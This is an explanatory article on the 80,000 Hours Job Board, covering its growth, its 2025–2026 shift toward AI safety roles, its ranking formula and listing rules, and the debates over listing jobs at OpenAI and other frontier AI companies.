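# The 80,000 Hours Job Board and recruitment into AI safety

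## What is the 80,000 Hours Job Board, and why does it now concentrate on AI?

The 80,000 Hours Job Board is a free online list of jobs, fellowships and other openings. Staff at 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, pick the listings by hand. The nonprofit's name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. The board covers several fields but now concentrates on artificial intelligence (AI). It is one of the main places where people look for jobs in AI safety, which includes research, policy and security work intended to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

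80,000 Hours dates from 2011. Its founders were deciding what to do with their own careers and, by their account, could find no good advice on questions such as whether to work on global or local poverty (80,000 Hours, 2016). It developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out what helps others most and then do it. In 2017 it was still legally the same entity as the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement (80,000 Hours, 2017). Its later parent was the Effective Ventures Foundation, which it left on 1 April 2025. A company now runs its programmes, and a separate charity takes donations and owns the intellectual property (80,000 Hours, 2025). In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours still counts itself part of the EA "ecosystem", while aiming to act on its own views and reach a much wider audience (80,000 Hours, 2026).

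The board is part of a department called Career Services, which also offers advising and headhunting. Advisers hold one-on-one calls with people who are planning a career, and headhunters search a database of more than 16,000 candidates on behalf of employers (De Santis, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*). Advising takes staff time for each person, and headhunting for each search. In 2024, the advising service received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. An extra visitor to the board takes almost no extra staff time, so the board can serve people whom the advisers would never have time to meet. The whole organisation had only 50 staff in the spring of 2026 (Koehler, 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*).

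### Beginnings and growth

The board began in 2017 as a page of about ten openings. It drew more than 70,000 views that year, but the staff knew of nobody who had clearly changed jobs because of it, and 80,000 Hours did not plan to invest any more in it. Within a few months, that plan changed. 80,000 Hours reported on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that a 2018 redesign had expanded the list from around 20 vacancies to over 100 and that traffic had doubled compared with the first half of the year. By December 80,000 Hours was counting 20,000 views a month and could name a few employers, including DeepMind, that had hired people through the board.

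More than 180,000 people used the job board in 2021. Early the next year 80,000 Hours advertised for a Head of Job Board, saying in *Open position* (2022) that it hoped millions of people a year would eventually find jobs there. The new head was to report to Niel Bowerman, who then directed both the board and the advising service and became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024. Conor Barnes now manages the board.

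80,000 Hours has published five years of figures for vacancies and for clicks through to employers' adverts. The last column below is the ratio of the two.

| Year | Vacancies published | Clicks on vacancies | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

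Vacancies tripled and clicks rose more than sixfold. Since 2022, most of the growth has come from more clicks per vacancy, as vacancies rose by 27% in two years while clicks more than doubled. 80,000 Hours credits automation and a better user experience. Its newsletter list also doubled over those two years, to about 560,000 subscribers, while it was spending heavily on advertising, so a bigger audience probably explains some of the rise. The figures are the organisation's best estimates, and its tracking methods have changed over time. Clicks also include people who open adverts without applying.

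### March 2025: the organisation turns to AGI

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and changes in 2025 and 2026 altered how much other work it did. In March 2025 it turned its "proactive effort" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gave three reasons. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern it, so people could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours could send more people into that work before those laws and norms were settled.

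The effect on the board was fairly small at first. 80,000 Hours said it would keep listing jobs outside AI but would set a higher bar for them. It said it was changing the board less than the website because writing an article about something else takes up time a writer could spend on AI, while adding a non-AI job to the board hardly makes AI jobs harder to find.

The staff moved some of their search time towards AI roles. For global health, animal welfare and climate change, they began to rely more on outside evaluators, and 80,000 Hours accepted that they might miss less established employers as a result. They also tagged certain roles as highlights, tested sorting by relevance as well as date, and rebuilt the page of recommended organisations around AGI. Barnes explained in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies* that the staff interpreted the new focus broadly. It included biosecurity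 (protection against dangerous pathogens), nuclear security and building the EA movement, because each would matter if AGI arrived soon. Barnes added that the board had not given every cause equal space before the change either.

### July 2026: experienced workers

Barnes announced a sharper second step in July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*. The board would stop posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It would still post entry-level and junior roles in those fields, under slightly wider criteria. Nothing would change for biosecurity, nuclear security, EA movement-building or macrostrategy, which is research into the large choices that shape humanity's long-term future.

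AI progress in 2026 was faster than Barnes had expected. Barnes now thought that transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, was quite plausible within five years, and that a plateau in capabilities was very unlikely. With so little time, Barnes thought the transition was relatively unlikely to go well by default. Few people were working on it, so each additional person could make a large difference. Barnes also argued that if TAI is close, how it goes will matter more for human health and for animals than any programme that ignores it. Barnes concluded that an experienced person who cares about malaria should therefore expect to do more good by working on AI.

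Junior roles remain on the board for a different reason. Barnes values them largely for career capital, the skills and connections that let someone do more good later, and notes that many EA charities in global health and animal welfare teach habits of careful estimation that are also useful in AI work. Barnes openly acknowledges that 80,000 Hours and the charities therefore want these jobs filled for different reasons. The charity wants a good analyst, while 80,000 Hours hopes the analyst will later move to AI. This is in some tension with the short timelines, since if TAI arrives within five years, someone starting in global health has only a few years to bring those skills to AI.

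The post also covers several objections. One is that work outside AI still produces results much more reliably. Barnes calls this fair but thinks the urgency and importance of AI outweigh it, without quantifying either side. Another is that some people's best opportunities lie elsewhere because of personal fit. The reply is that fit usually depends on the type of role and not on the cause, since every field needs operations, strategy and communications staff, and that any impact bar will exclude some people's best option but give everyone else clear advice. This seems right for an operations manager but much less convincing for an epidemiologist or livestock specialist with fifteen years in the field, and people at that stage are the ones who lose listings.

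Barnes expects little damage from the possible loss of audience and says that even a real decline would not justify posting roles that look less promising. The final objection is that 80,000 Hours should hedge because it may be wrong. Barnes agrees that it may be wrong and that reasonable people could rate the other causes just as highly, but the response is to link more prominently to other boards instead of keeping the roles.

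This reasoning differs greatly from that of the year before. In 2025 the constraint was staff time, and 80,000 Hours kept non-AI listings because they used so little of it. By 2026 it wanted the board to show readers what it believes the best options are. By that standard, a senior malaria job is a poor recommendation, however little time it takes to post.

### The people who disagreed

The most detailed public criticism came before Barnes's decision on senior roles, in response to the plans that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted on the EA Forum. A commenter named Rocky welcomed the AGI work but wanted it done under a new name. Rocky argued that newer and smaller projects could not, in the short term, replace a careers service that covered many causes and had thirteen years of refinement, high search rankings and the community's trust. Rocky also argued from within the AI worldview that if TAI is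 five years away, the world needs its nuclear and pandemic specialists to be at their most effective now, whether or not they accept the forecast. A staff member replied that the team had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that it was harder to decide what to do with its existing staff and its existing site, which did not convey the urgency the team felt.

Zach, who worked on AI full time, objected in the same 80,000 Hours (2025) thread to central EA organisations committing entirely to a single cause. Zach cited survey results in which about 30% of people in the movement said they would not have joined if it had not focused on their top cause, and pointed out that shorter timelines do not by themselves make AGI more dangerous. Zach also thought that ranking existential risk above everything else requires longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future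 generations is among the most important things anyone can do. Greg Colbourn disagreed, arguing that people can want to avoid being killed by AI without any theory about future generations. The reply was that wanting to avoid this does not show that the next hour of work does more good there than in animal welfare or global health.

Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, replied that organisations should act on what they believe. She conceded that the change could still be a mistake, because it might put off part of the audience, rest on a wrong estimate of the risk, or damage the movement in the long term. Barnes's 2026 argument avoids the dispute over longtermism by appealing to the health of people and animals in the near future, but this makes it depend even more on the forecast.

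Other complaints were about how 80,000 Hours handled the change. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer to the movement thought the change might well be justified but was wary of the lack of transparency and consultation. Barnes sympathised with the organisations that felt left behind, adding, "I hate that this is the timeline we're in." Nick Laing, another forum user, replied that the announcement would have been far better if it had opened with that sentiment.

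### What the 88% figure can show

80,000 Hours published click data to support the view that the 2026 change would affect few users. Since the board first changed focus in 2025, roughly 88% of its users had clicked only or mostly on TAI-relevant roles, 4% on an even mixture, and 8% only or mostly on other roles.

It is tempting to read this as a measure of what users want. But people can only click on what they find, and the count begins just when the staff started to search less for other roles and to push AI roles up the page. The board's help page, where 80,000 Hours sets out its sorting rules, shows how strong that push can be. Under the option called "New", roles appear by date, and staff ratings affect the order only within a day's batch. Two other options give each role a score:

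score = (staff rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^p × 1000

where p is 1.8 for "Recent Ranked" and 1.1 for "Ranked". A smaller p makes a role sink more slowly with age. Suppose staff rate one role 9 and another 0. The first stays ahead until it is about 3.6 times as old as the second under "Recent Ranked", and about 8 times as old under "Ranked". If staff give AI roles higher ratings, as their stated views suggest, those roles stay near the top for longer and collect more clicks.

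The categories exaggerate the pattern further. If four in five of the roles people saw were TAI-relevant, and every user clicked three at random, about 90% of users would count as having clicked only or mostly TAI-relevant roles, even though none of them had a preference. The true proportions may be quite different, but the published percentages cannot show whether users preferred AI roles or mostly saw AI roles. Clicks per role shown in each field would better distinguish the two.

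The figure works reasonably well for Barnes's narrower purpose. If few current users click on other roles, for whatever reason, removing some of those roles will affect few current users. Still, 8% would be more than 14,000 people, even if the audience were no larger than in 2021.

### The other boards

Readers looking for other kinds of jobs have several alternatives, three of which 80,000 Hours recommends by name. The nearest equivalent is the board run by Probably Good, a careers nonprofit that defines impactful jobs more broadly. Probably Good opened it in May 2024, partly to cover causes that had few listings on existing boards, and it was strong in global health from the first week. The board is smaller than the 80,000 Hours one, but *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* reported fivefold growth in twelve months and well over 100,000 clicks, roughly a tenth of what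 the 80,000 Hours board received in 2024.

The EA Opportunities Board selects listings more by community, concentrating on EA organisations across all causes. It used to carry mostly internships, volunteering and part-time work for people starting out. The Centre for Effective Altruism took it over in early 2025 and added full-time jobs in April 2026. Monthly visitors rose from about 1,500 to 7,900 in that time. In a survey, nearly half of its visitors said they used none of the other popular boards. Animal Advocacy Careers covers only animal welfare, and the jobs page on AISafety.com, a directory for people entering AI safety, covers only that field.

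These boards are less independent of one another than the list suggests. When the EA Opportunities Board began to carry full-time jobs, both 80,000 Hours and Probably Good shared listings with it. 80,000 Hours also publishes its listings as an open spreadsheet that anybody can filter and republish. *80k's job board has an amazing Airtable view* describes how volunteers used the spreadsheet to build a board for software developers in an hour or two, after a search for "engineering" on the original returned 170 jobs, three quarters of them unrelated to software. If 80,000 Hours leaves out a senior job in global health, every feed that only copies its data lacks that job too, and the employer has to rely on boards that do their own searching. Barnes says that 80,000 Hours has been coordinating with the three boards it recommends so that they can continue to support such employers.

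## How does the board decide which roles to list, including those at AI companies?

The board lists roles that let someone contribute directly to solving one of the problems 80,000 Hours ranks as most pressing, or that build career capital for solving them later. Many roles do both. 80,000 Hours' definition of career capital includes skills, connections, experience, knowledge and credentials.

The staff consider only publicly advertised vacancies. They regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, and hear about other roles from experts, colleagues and outsiders who send in links. When they know both the organisation and the type of role, they normally look at the details for less than a minute. They often take longer over an unfamiliar employer or a doubtful role, and sometimes ask someone who knows the field for advice. A language model helps them condense the descriptions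 of the roles they list into bullet points.

At one minute each, the 5,498 vacancies published in 2024 would have taken about 92 hours to review, although the staff presumably also read many adverts that they turned down. In a minute, a reviewer can read an advert and see which team the job is in, but can't find out whether the company gives that team the people and computing power it needs. For a familiar employer, the decision therefore depends mostly on what the staff already think of the employer and of that type of role.

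### What the board misses

The board probably lists too few roles in fields where 80,000 Hours has less expertise, at new organisations it has not heard of, and outside the US and UK. The last gap is partly because staff struggle to find and check adverts in other languages. The board may also miss good jobs at large organisations that advertise more vacancies than staff can review. These could well include frontier AI companies, which hire fast and for many kinds of work.

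Other jobs are never advertised. Barnes has estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the EA movement happen without a public posting. This figure is an impression, but if it is even roughly right, the board is a poor guide to the movement's senior openings.

80,000 Hours asks readers to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral. It also warns them not to judge a field's importance by its number of roles, since that number fluctuates.

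### How ratings change the order

The "Recent Ranked" and "Ranked" sorting options score a role by adding one to its rating and dividing the result by its age in working days, raised to the power of 1.8 and 1.1 respectively. 80,000 Hours adapted both formulas from an old one used by the link-sharing site Hacker News. Adding one gives roles rated zero a score above zero, and counting only working days keeps scores from falling over a weekend.

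Suppose the staff rate role A 9 and role B 3, and publish A one working day before B. These ratings are invented.

| Role | Rating | Age in working days | "Recent Ranked" score | "Ranked" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2,872 | 4,665 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| A, a working day later | 9 | 3 | 1,384 | 2,987 |
| B, a working day later | 3 | 2 | 1,149 | 1,866 |

On the first day, role B appears above role A under "Recent Ranked" but below it under "Ranked". A day later, A is above B under both, so even the option that favours new roles keeps B above a role that staff rate much more highly for only one day.

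### Telling impact from career capital

The formulas use a single rating, so readers cannot tell whether a highly ranked job is valuable in itself or mainly as training. In 2023 Yonatan Cale, an EA Forum user, complained that the rest of the board did not make this clear either. Cale had thought the board was a list of high-impact jobs, then learned that it also included jobs chosen mainly for career capital.

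Cale polled EA users of Twitter on the question. Of 140 votes, 55% were for the answer that the voter had not known this and thought it was important, and the other answers got about 15% each. The voters were people who happened to see the poll, and they learned from its wording what the problem was before they answered. The poll is decent evidence that some people misunderstood the board, but weak evidence of how many of its users did.

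Cale also argued that, while someone might reasonably take a harmful job in order to do more good, it is wrong to send other people into such a job without telling them. An employee who is supposed to improve an organisation from the inside needs to know that. Many of the board's users had arrived through search engines and marketing and had little contact with EA, so they were unlikely to guess.

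Kush, then the board's new product manager, replied that very few roles fit into just one category. He said the most impactful roles are also excellent for career capital, and a very capable person can have a lot of impact in a job meant mostly for learning. He admitted that the team had not explained this well and promised that the board would mark organisations on its top recommended list, link each employer to its EA Forum page, rewrite its tagline and put a feedback form on the homepage. Cale welcomed the plans but pointed out that readers would still have no obvious place to say that an organisation was harmful, or to see whether anyone else had said so.

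Cale considered the criticism mostly resolved by September 2023, but added a note on 20 August 2026 that the board looked misleading again. Barnes disagreed, pointing out that cards for skill-building roles carry a "Career development" tag, and that the menu of areas and the help page both explain the tag.

The tag deals with only part of the complaint, because 80,000 Hours also expects career capital to be a main benefit of entry-level and junior jobs that directly address a problem. Since July 2026, for example, it has kept junior roles in global health and animal welfare largely for that reason. A reader who relies on the tag could easily mistake one of these for a job that 80,000 Hours picked for its immediate results.

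### Endorsing the role and not the organisation

When the staff list a role, they endorse that role and not the employer. They may dislike the organisation's mission or see little promise in its other jobs. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons for this. First, people in a large organisation do very different things, some good and some bad, so a role can have a different effect from the organisation as a whole. Second, the most important organisations in a field are often controversial, such as governments and large technology companies, and 80,000 Hours thinks socially minded people should not simply dismiss them.

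80,000 Hours does not recommend roles that directly cause serious harm, and thinks that "the greater good" hardly ever justifies taking one. A role that does little direct harm inside a harmful organisation may still be worth taking for its own impact, for the chance to improve the organisation, or for the skills it builds. But it should be significantly better than the person's other options, because working there can change someone's values or signal support for harmful work. When the options are close, 80,000 Hours prefers an employer that does good overall.

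Barnes has also said that the board would not post a role that the staff thought net harmful in the hope that a user would do less damage than the next applicant. Barnes called that "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". The board also would not post a job that someone had to do badly in order to do good. It might post one in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a board user, who typically knows more about EA, would make it better, though Barnes could not immediately think of an example. The board's policy is not to post capabilities roles at frontier AI companies, meaning jobs whose main effect is to make models more powerful. The staff have also left out some OpenAI jobs that looked related to safety because they were not confident that safety was the real focus.

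The staff can apply most of these rules by reading a job advert, but they cannot tell whether the job is significantly better than a particular reader's other options. The reader has to judge that, possibly without ever having opened the help page.

### Manifund

One decision in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with the rule. Manifund is a charity that runs a funding platform and has close ties to EA. On 11 September, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced that the charity had hired Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research. Alameda was the trading firm tied to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 harmed its customers and damaged the EA movement. Ellison had been using the pseudonym "Carol" at Manifund since July. Austin Chen, Manifund's chief executive, argued for redemption because Ellison had admitted her faults, worked to repay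 creditors and served her time in prison.

Barnes later wrote on the EA Forum about taking down Manifund's opportunities "on reading the news", without announcing the removal. Barnes did not name the news or give a date, but the hire almost certainly prompted the decision, which would date it to 11 September or soon after. Other EA organisations were also withdrawing. *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism would stop giving Manifund a platform, including recruiting booths at its events. The Centre's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, said that Ellison had not done the work to earn back the community's trust and that Manifund had not earned trust as its steward.

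Barnes did not point to a fault in any particular vacancy, so this looks like a decision about a whole organisation. It may still be defensible, because a role in a very small charity depends heavily on its few colleagues, and Chen said that Manifund had been "just me" before Ellison arrived. The worry about signalling support could also apply. But Barnes gave neither reason, and in 2024 the board kept listing some OpenAI roles after Barnes had lost confidence in that company's commitment to safety. Leaving the decision unannounced also seems inconsistent with the advice to treat a missing role as a neutral signal, since Manifund's roles were missing because of a negative judgement that readers had no way to know about.

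### The review behind the AI company listings

For roles at AI companies, the board's main guide is the 80,000 Hours career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version, said in 2024 that the board listed only roles consistent with the review. Barnes said that the board's descriptions of leading AI companies had linked to it since June 2023, apart from a few weeks when someone accidentally removed the links.

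The verdict, "it's complicated", has not changed since the first version, but the advice has become more cautious. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that many roles at these companies could do a lot to reduce risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety. It thought advancing capabilities was probably harmful in general, but it expected many such jobs, especially junior ones, to do no harm, and guessed that it was sometimes right to recommend them.

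In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the review because the previous year's events had made it more worried. The new version, published that August, covers the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. It also covers the departure of senior safety staff, whose team had reportedly not received the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised. 80,000 Hours now wrote that *some* roles had high potential, and it widened the list of jobs to avoid.

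It still favours four kinds of work:

- technical safety research and engineering
- some research and advocacy on AI governance
- policies and procedures for releasing models safely
- information security, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft

People doing this work inside a company may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would outside. 80,000 Hours thinks they can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is increasing it. The company's character matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is probably useful at any company, while communications work is useful only at a responsible one.

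It advises most people to avoid the great majority of these jobs, including research and engineering to build more powerful models, as well as business, product, marketing, design, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". In 2023 the equivalent warning covered only work on training very large models more efficiently, and marketing, commercial and fundraising roles.

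### Speeding up AI

The reason for avoiding so many ordinary jobs is that they speed up AI development. Frontier companies are under heavy competitive pressure to build very powerful general AI. Nearly every job that helps such a company succeed, whether by improving the models or by bringing in customers and investors, also helps it build that AI sooner. That leaves less time to make the technology safe. 80,000 Hours considers this argument very powerful but qualifies it in several ways.

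Safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably accelerated the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says experts disagree about which research does.

80,000 Hours also thought that, within capabilities work, training larger models on more data contributed most to acceleration, and that work done after this initial training, such as fine-tuning, contributed less. This view became harder to defend in September 2024, a month after the rewrite, when OpenAI released o1, a model that got much of its improved reasoning from reinforcement learning after the initial training.

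Delay may also increase some risks. If computing power keeps growing while other progress slows (a "hardware overhang"), AI could later advance suddenly, leaving society less time to adapt to models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. An unusually responsible company, if one exists, might also reduce risk by staying ahead of careless ones. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against work whose main effect is to speed up transformative AI, but it allows exceptions.

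One possible exception is doing capabilities work for a while to learn. For a companion article, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people about this and published the 11 replies. One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add about 1/6,000 to capabilities research, while that person's later safety work might be worth much more. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to excuse unethical acts, but does not reject it outright. The estimate is also based on the average conference author, and someone who joins a small team training a frontier model could easily contribute far more.

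### "Someone else would do it anyway"

80,000 Hours finds it a weak argument that turning down a harmful job at an AI company changes nothing because many other people apply. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and doing a harmful job better makes things worse. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra able applicant probably increases the total amount of work done. 80,000 Hours also thinks that the effect of one candidate replacing another is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, and that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even if it would happen regardless.

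Someone who takes a job at an AI company can add to the harm it does by doing better work than the runner-up would have, but this effect could be small because the runner-up may be nearly as good. The talent shortage matters more, because the company may not be able to fill every post with someone equally able.

### Staying independent

Someone who joins an AI company may gradually adopt its views for social reasons, and high pay can make it hard to leave. 80,000 Hours recommends spending time with safety researchers elsewhere, keeping friends whose income does not depend on the company, and saving enough to be able to quit. It also tells employees to watch for changes in their own work, since it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other jobs. It advises judging an employer by costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, before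 considering official statements or the opinions of colleagues, whom the company has in effect selected for agreeing with it.

People who leave an AI company are not always independent of it afterwards. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Governments and outside evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in an AI company. 80,000 Hours suggests comparing any offer with jobs at government institutes, think tanks and nonprofit research groups, which carry fewer of these risks.

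80,000 Hours has a possible conflict of interest of its own, which it discloses in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The footnote is attached to a link to Karnofsky's article on how AI companies can reduce risk, so readers are less likely to connect it with a later passage reporting that AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies on safety, ranked Anthropic first. That ranking came from outside 80,000 Hours, and the tie does not show that the funder influenced the advice. But the disclosure is relevant to anyone using the review to choose between companies, and it would be more useful next to the passage comparing them.

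### An ageing guide

80,000 Hours did not revise the review between March and September 2026. The review still describes the leading companies "as of summer 2024", although a line about OpenAI's legal structure extends into 2025. Its forecast is old too. 80,000 Hours writes that companies could build highly powerful general AI "potentially in the next few decades", whereas Barnes justified the board's July 2026 changes by saying that transformative AI was quite plausible within five years. A shorter timeline makes the acceleration argument more urgent and weakens the case for taking a company job to build career capital, a case that depends partly on junior staff having many years to use what they learn.

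## Should the board list jobs at frontier AI companies?

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an EA Forum user, emailed 80,000 Hours to object to jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board. Some had no obvious connection with safety. OpenAI was hiring an IT support engineer, and a software engineer to build products. Anthropic was hiring a technical product manager, and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to work out how customers could get the best results from its models. The board's tagline described its jobs as handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems.

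Ellen thought that the race between these companies was making AI more dangerous, and that many of the people the board sent to them did not know about it. Ellen also worried that even sincere safety researchers would make the companies look responsible, which could help them avoid stricter rules and attract more idealistic engineers. The staff removed one listing and referred Ellen to their articles on the subject. Ellen later described the exchange in a comment on Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). According to the comment, Ellen replied by criticizing the articles, and the staff answered only that they were considering writing more about the trade-offs.

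Ellen published the complaint in February 2024, when similar jobs were still on the board. Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that technical safety research at these companies was not harmful on balance, and that even a non-safety role there could be the best career step for some readers. Hilton called this the core reason for listing the jobs. Hilton argued that people build career capital at a fast-growing, high-performing company because they learn a lot and leave with a strong credential and good connections.

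This argument has a timing problem, because an IT support engineer helps the company from the first week but benefits safety only if they later move into safety work. 80,000 Hours did remove the prompt engineering job after deciding that it fell below the current bar. Both removals followed complaints from the same outsider, which suggests that the staff's own checks were letting doubtful jobs through.

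### The call to remove OpenAI

OpenAI's reputation for safety got much worse in the next few months. It had promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had at the time. The team, which was trying to find ways to control AI far more capable than people, reportedly got far less than that, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 when Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left. That month, the agreements that kept departing staff from criticising OpenAI became public. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board of directors, said Sam Altman had repeatedly misled the directors.

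On 3 July 2024 Raemon, another forum user, argued that 80,000 Hours and similar organisations should stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but said they would need to keep their own judgement under social pressure and distinguish research that reduces extinction risk from research that mostly improves the next product, and that a job board cannot select for those skills. Raemon did not object to 80,000 Hours publishing articles about such jobs, because an article can explain the considerations at length.

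Raemon wanted OpenAI to be able to return to the board, but only after actions that would be hard to fake. Raemon thought Altman's departure would be enough but a new safety team would not. Raemon also leaned towards removing Anthropic, though with less confidence, and guessed that a disclaimer might be enough for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Another user, Ben Millwood, doubted that the decision would worry anybody at OpenAI, and Raemon agreed that the community had no real bargaining power. The case for removal therefore had to rest on how the listings affected their readers and the wider community's understanding of OpenAI.

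Barnes replied the same day and conceded a great deal, including a loss of confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety. But the board endorsed roles rather than organisations. Since the news broke, it had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI advertised. Barnes said the board had previously also listed jobs less closely connected to safety. Ellen pointed out that this understated the change, since Hilton had been defending non-safety roles only five months earlier. Ellen also noted that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic.

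### How the OpenAI notice changed

Each OpenAI listing carried a short notice about the company. Barnes admitted to having neglected it and rewrote it twice in five weeks.

| | Early July 2024 | 5 July 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of company | "leading" | "leading" | "frontier" |
| What the board does with these jobs | not stated | "We recommend specific positions" | "We post specific opportunities" |
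| Other jobs at OpenAI | not mentioned | not necessarily recommended | not necessarily recommended |
| What the career review covers | "considerations" | "considerations" | "concerns about doing harm" |
| OpenAI's conduct | in the news over its safety work | not mentioned | "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices" |

Critics had suggested much of the new wording. The July text closely followed a proposal by the user peterbarnett. The August text used several of Raemon's phrases but left out Raemon's advice that applicants judge for themselves whether a role was net positive. Barnes also added the phrase about doing harm to the notices for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

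The August notice was a real improvement, but a mild one. Few readers would notice the change from "recommend" to "post", and "HR practices" is a vague description of threats to take back shares that employees had already earned. The phrase linked to a newspaper article about clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought a friend considering OpenAI would need to hear about the shares first. The notice also did not mention the missing computing power, which is probably what an applicant for a safety research job most needs to know about. Barnes had kept the text short so that people would not skip it, but one user had looked for the July version and could not find it.

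### Does the employer matter if the role is good?

Barnes has a strong case for listing information security jobs. Even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and the world is better off if nobody steals them, so the job is useful if the company acts only out of self-interest. Raemon disagreed only weakly, arguing that OpenAI had exploited the EA community and should have to find its own security staff, and admitted to having no decisive argument.

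Safety research depends much more on the employer. Barnes expected these jobs to be worthwhile even if the safety teams had little political power and came second to capabilities work. A user called Rebecca replied that listing a role implies that the organisation is run well enough for a newcomer to do the job. People who had held similar jobs at OpenAI had not received the computing power they were promised. Rebecca added that such a job might not build much career capital, because a researcher without resources mostly learns office politics. This is a good objection, because a researcher needs computing power and some influence over what the company does with the results, and management controls both.

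Elizabeth, another critic in the thread under Raemon's post, argued that no job board should list a company that had held employees' earned pay hostage. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, replied that a job can treat people badly and still do a lot of good, as with a badly paid but crucial government post. Elizabeth answered that low pay is visible in the advert, whereas OpenAI had misled people about the terms of their employment. Kaufman agreed that this counted seriously against OpenAI but didn't think it should automatically rule out a listing. An applicant in July 2024 could at least have read about the agreements first, so this objection is a stronger argument for a blunt warning than for removal.

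Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that hiring more safety staff could make OpenAI harder to assess, because those who had signed secret agreements could not tell outsiders what they had seen.

### Safety-washing, and two tests for spotting it

Safety-washing means presenting ordinary product or capabilities work as safety work. Raemon asked how the board would know if OpenAI were doing this, and gave the example of a live advert for an Alignment Science researcher. Most of the duties listed, such as writing training code and running experiments, would fit almost any machine-learning job. OpenAI was looking for people who wanted to push the limits of what language models can do and who wanted powerful AI to stay under human control. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities job.

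Barnes put more weight on the description of the team, which was working on ways to make AI follow human intentions even when people can no longer supervise it directly. Barnes did not think such descriptions were "straightforward lies".

In the same comment, Barnes named two developments that would count against listing a team's jobs:

- The team publishes no relevant safety research for about a year.
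- The team's stated goal changes to put less emphasis on safety.

Raemon replied the next day that the promise of computing power had also been made in writing, and that lying was only one possibility. The same advert could describe a team whose work on current models prepares it for more dangerous ones, a team that wrongly believes its work does this, or a team that calls its work alignment for publicity.

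Barnes's two tests are useful because outsiders can check them, but they would not have exposed the problem at OpenAI that started the dispute. OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it about ten months later, in May 2024, so the team could have published nothing without failing the first test. The second test would not have helped either, because the team's stated goal was entirely about safety and the problem was its supply of computing power.

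The tests also suit some teams better than others. Of the three OpenAI teams Barnes discussed, Alignment Science is the easiest to check because research is its main product. Barnes said that research that didn't match the team's description would be a reason to reconsider. The Preparedness team tracks catastrophic risks from frontier models and prepares for them. Some of that work may never lead to a paper, so a year with few publications would be weaker evidence against the team. Barnes was least sure about Safety Systems, where safety work was more likely to blend into product work, and thought the board might need to be more selective about its jobs. A team can also drift towards product work while its stated goal stays the same.

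Both problems may be growing. The introduction to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites evidence that AI companies are keeping more of their findings internal and tying research teams more closely to product teams. Greater secrecy could make a good team fail the publication test, and closer ties to products could make a team worse even if it still passes both tests. A better test would include asking former members whether the team had the resources it needed and whether the company acted on its findings. Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements with departing staff made it hard to get honest answers.

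### Who needs the listing?

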